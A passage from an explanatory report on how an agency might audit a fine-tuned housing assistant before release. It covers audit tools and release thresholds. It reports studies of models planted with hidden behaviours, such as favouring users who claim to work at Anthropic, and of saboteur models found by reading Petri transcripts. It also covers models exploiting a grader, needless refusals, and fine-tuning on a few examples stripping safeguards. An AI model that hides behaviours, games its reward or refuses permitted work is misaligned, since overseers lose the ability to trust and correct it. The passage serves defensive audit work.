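| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri | 30.9% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Choosing how the answer begins, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |

Without a second model to write varied prompts, the last three tools gave no improvement over ordinary chat. Some tools misled the agent with false clues and made it perform worse. How the researchers trained the tested models mattered as much as the tools did. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest.

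One planted behavior resembles the social biases the housing agency has to look for. The model praised everything that Anthropic researchers showed it but treated other people normally. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. When the agent had the model write users' messages, the model wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two of the models. An auditor who always plays the same kind of user would probably miss this favouritism.

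Some audit failures may be due to the test models rather than the auditor. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that, of 13 AuditBench models checked, only seven showed their behavior in more than half of their answers to triggering prompts and clearly more often than an ordinary Qwen model. AuditBench's main results come from Llama models, so this check doesn't show how many of those would fail.

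Treutlein and colleagues ran a test closer to a release decision. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts for each of five models, the three saboteurs and two harmless ones. A human auditor then had two hours to classify the models and got all five right. Petri's summaries and average scores identified only one saboteur, because they obscured clear evidence in single transcripts among thousands of others. The auditor found that evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

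The same can happen in the agency's audit. If 2,990 conversations have a harm score of 0.05 and ten have a score of 1, the average is 0.053, which looks harmless, so somebody has to read the ten. The saboteurs in this test did not try to hide, so catching them doesn't show that the same audit would catch one that tries to.

### Deciding whether to release

The agency should write down its release thresholds before it sees the results. Otherwise it may explain away a bad one, as OpenAI did when it weighed testers' unease about GPT-4o against good scores. These thresholds are hypothetical:

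| Check | Condition for release |
|---|---|
| Task | At least 4 points more accurate than the starting model |
| Invented deadlines | None in 3,000 conversations |
| Harmful answers | No severe ones, and no increase in minor ones beyond 1 point |
| Needless refusals | No increase beyond 2 points |
| Gap between dialect and standard English | No growth beyond 2 points |
| Blind reading | The lawyer reports no serious new type of error |

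The limits on increases should apply to the upper end of the 95% interval. If needless refusals rise from 3 to 7 in 100 questions, the change is not statistically significant, so a rule that blocks only significant increases would let the model pass, even though the true increase could plausibly be 8 points. Under that rule, the agency's model also has a better chance of passing if the test is small. Applying the limits to the upper end gives the agency a reason to run a larger test.

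One named person whose project does not depend on the release should have the power to refuse it. The housing lawyer could have this power for legal errors. If the agency overrules her, it should have to record why.

A staged release limits the harm from faults that the audit missed. The agency might let staff use the assistant first, then use it for 1% of tenants' conversations, and then 10%. If one conversation in 1,000 contains an invented deadline, a million conversations would contain about 1,000, but the first 1% would contain about ten. This helps only if somebody finds those ten, so the agency has to keep checking deadlines and give tenants an easy way to report errors. It should also expand the release only after enough conversations have passed the same thresholds.

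The agency needs a working copy of the previous assistant and should practise switching back to it. The copies that a fine-tuning service keeps automatically may be unsuitable. OpenAI's service, for example, keeps the three checkpoints with the highest reward on the validation questions, and these could be the three most affected if the model has learned to exploit the grader. A customer can pause a job to save an earlier checkpoint, and should do so before the reward has risen far.

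The agency should keep every version of its reward specification and code, together with a list of the models trained with each. In 2022, Gilbert and colleagues proposed recording such information in Reward Reports, documents that developers update throughout a system's life. The agency's record should also include audit results and the name of the person who approved the release. When a tenant reports a false deadline months later, staff can then find which reward produced it and which other models share the fault.

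### How much of this is established practice

Most of this procedure is a recommendation. Anthropic says it audited several Claude models before release, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.5, and OpenAI documents automatic release thresholds for its customers' models. Both accounts are self-reported. There is little public evidence of what smaller organisations do before releasing a fine-tuned model.

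The available training software gives little help with auditing. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 14 frameworks for reinforcement learning. Thirteen had a mechanism for measuring capabilities, five for choosing or accepting a version, and none for auditing risks. Developers can also run audits with separate tools, which these figures don't cover. The survey also describes research systems that test each proposed change against the current version and keep the information needed to reverse it, but these examples don't show how common such tests are elsewhere.

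### What fine-tuning services check

OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm, violence and illicit advice. It blocks the model if the failed answers in any category exceed that category's preset threshold. The customer can see which categories caused the block.

The finished model needs testing because screening the training data is not enough. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) summarises experiments in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, removed many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards. In other experiments, 10 to 100 examples that moderation tools did not flag had a similar effect. Bait, the defence that probes a customer's reward during training, would add an earlier check.

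OpenAI's categories do not cover most of the faults the housing agency is worried about, including wrong deadlines, needless refusals and less accurate answers for tenants who write in dialect. OpenAI tells customers to run their own evaluations as well.

### What the law requires

Duties under the EU's AI Act depend partly on how people use a system. A system that helps a public authority decide who qualifies for essential benefits or services counts as high-risk. Its provider must manage risks, examine the training data for bias, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. An assistant that ranked applications for public housing could fall into this category, but one that only explained the rules probably would not. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2,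 2027 for listed uses such as public benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Separate duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies such a model generally becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. It must then document the modification, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data it added. The agency's fine-tuning would use a tiny fraction of that computing power.

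New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires bias audits only for automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary. The audit compares how often the tool selects or favours people by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law does not cover housing advice, and selection rates would not reveal that some tenants get less accurate answers than others.
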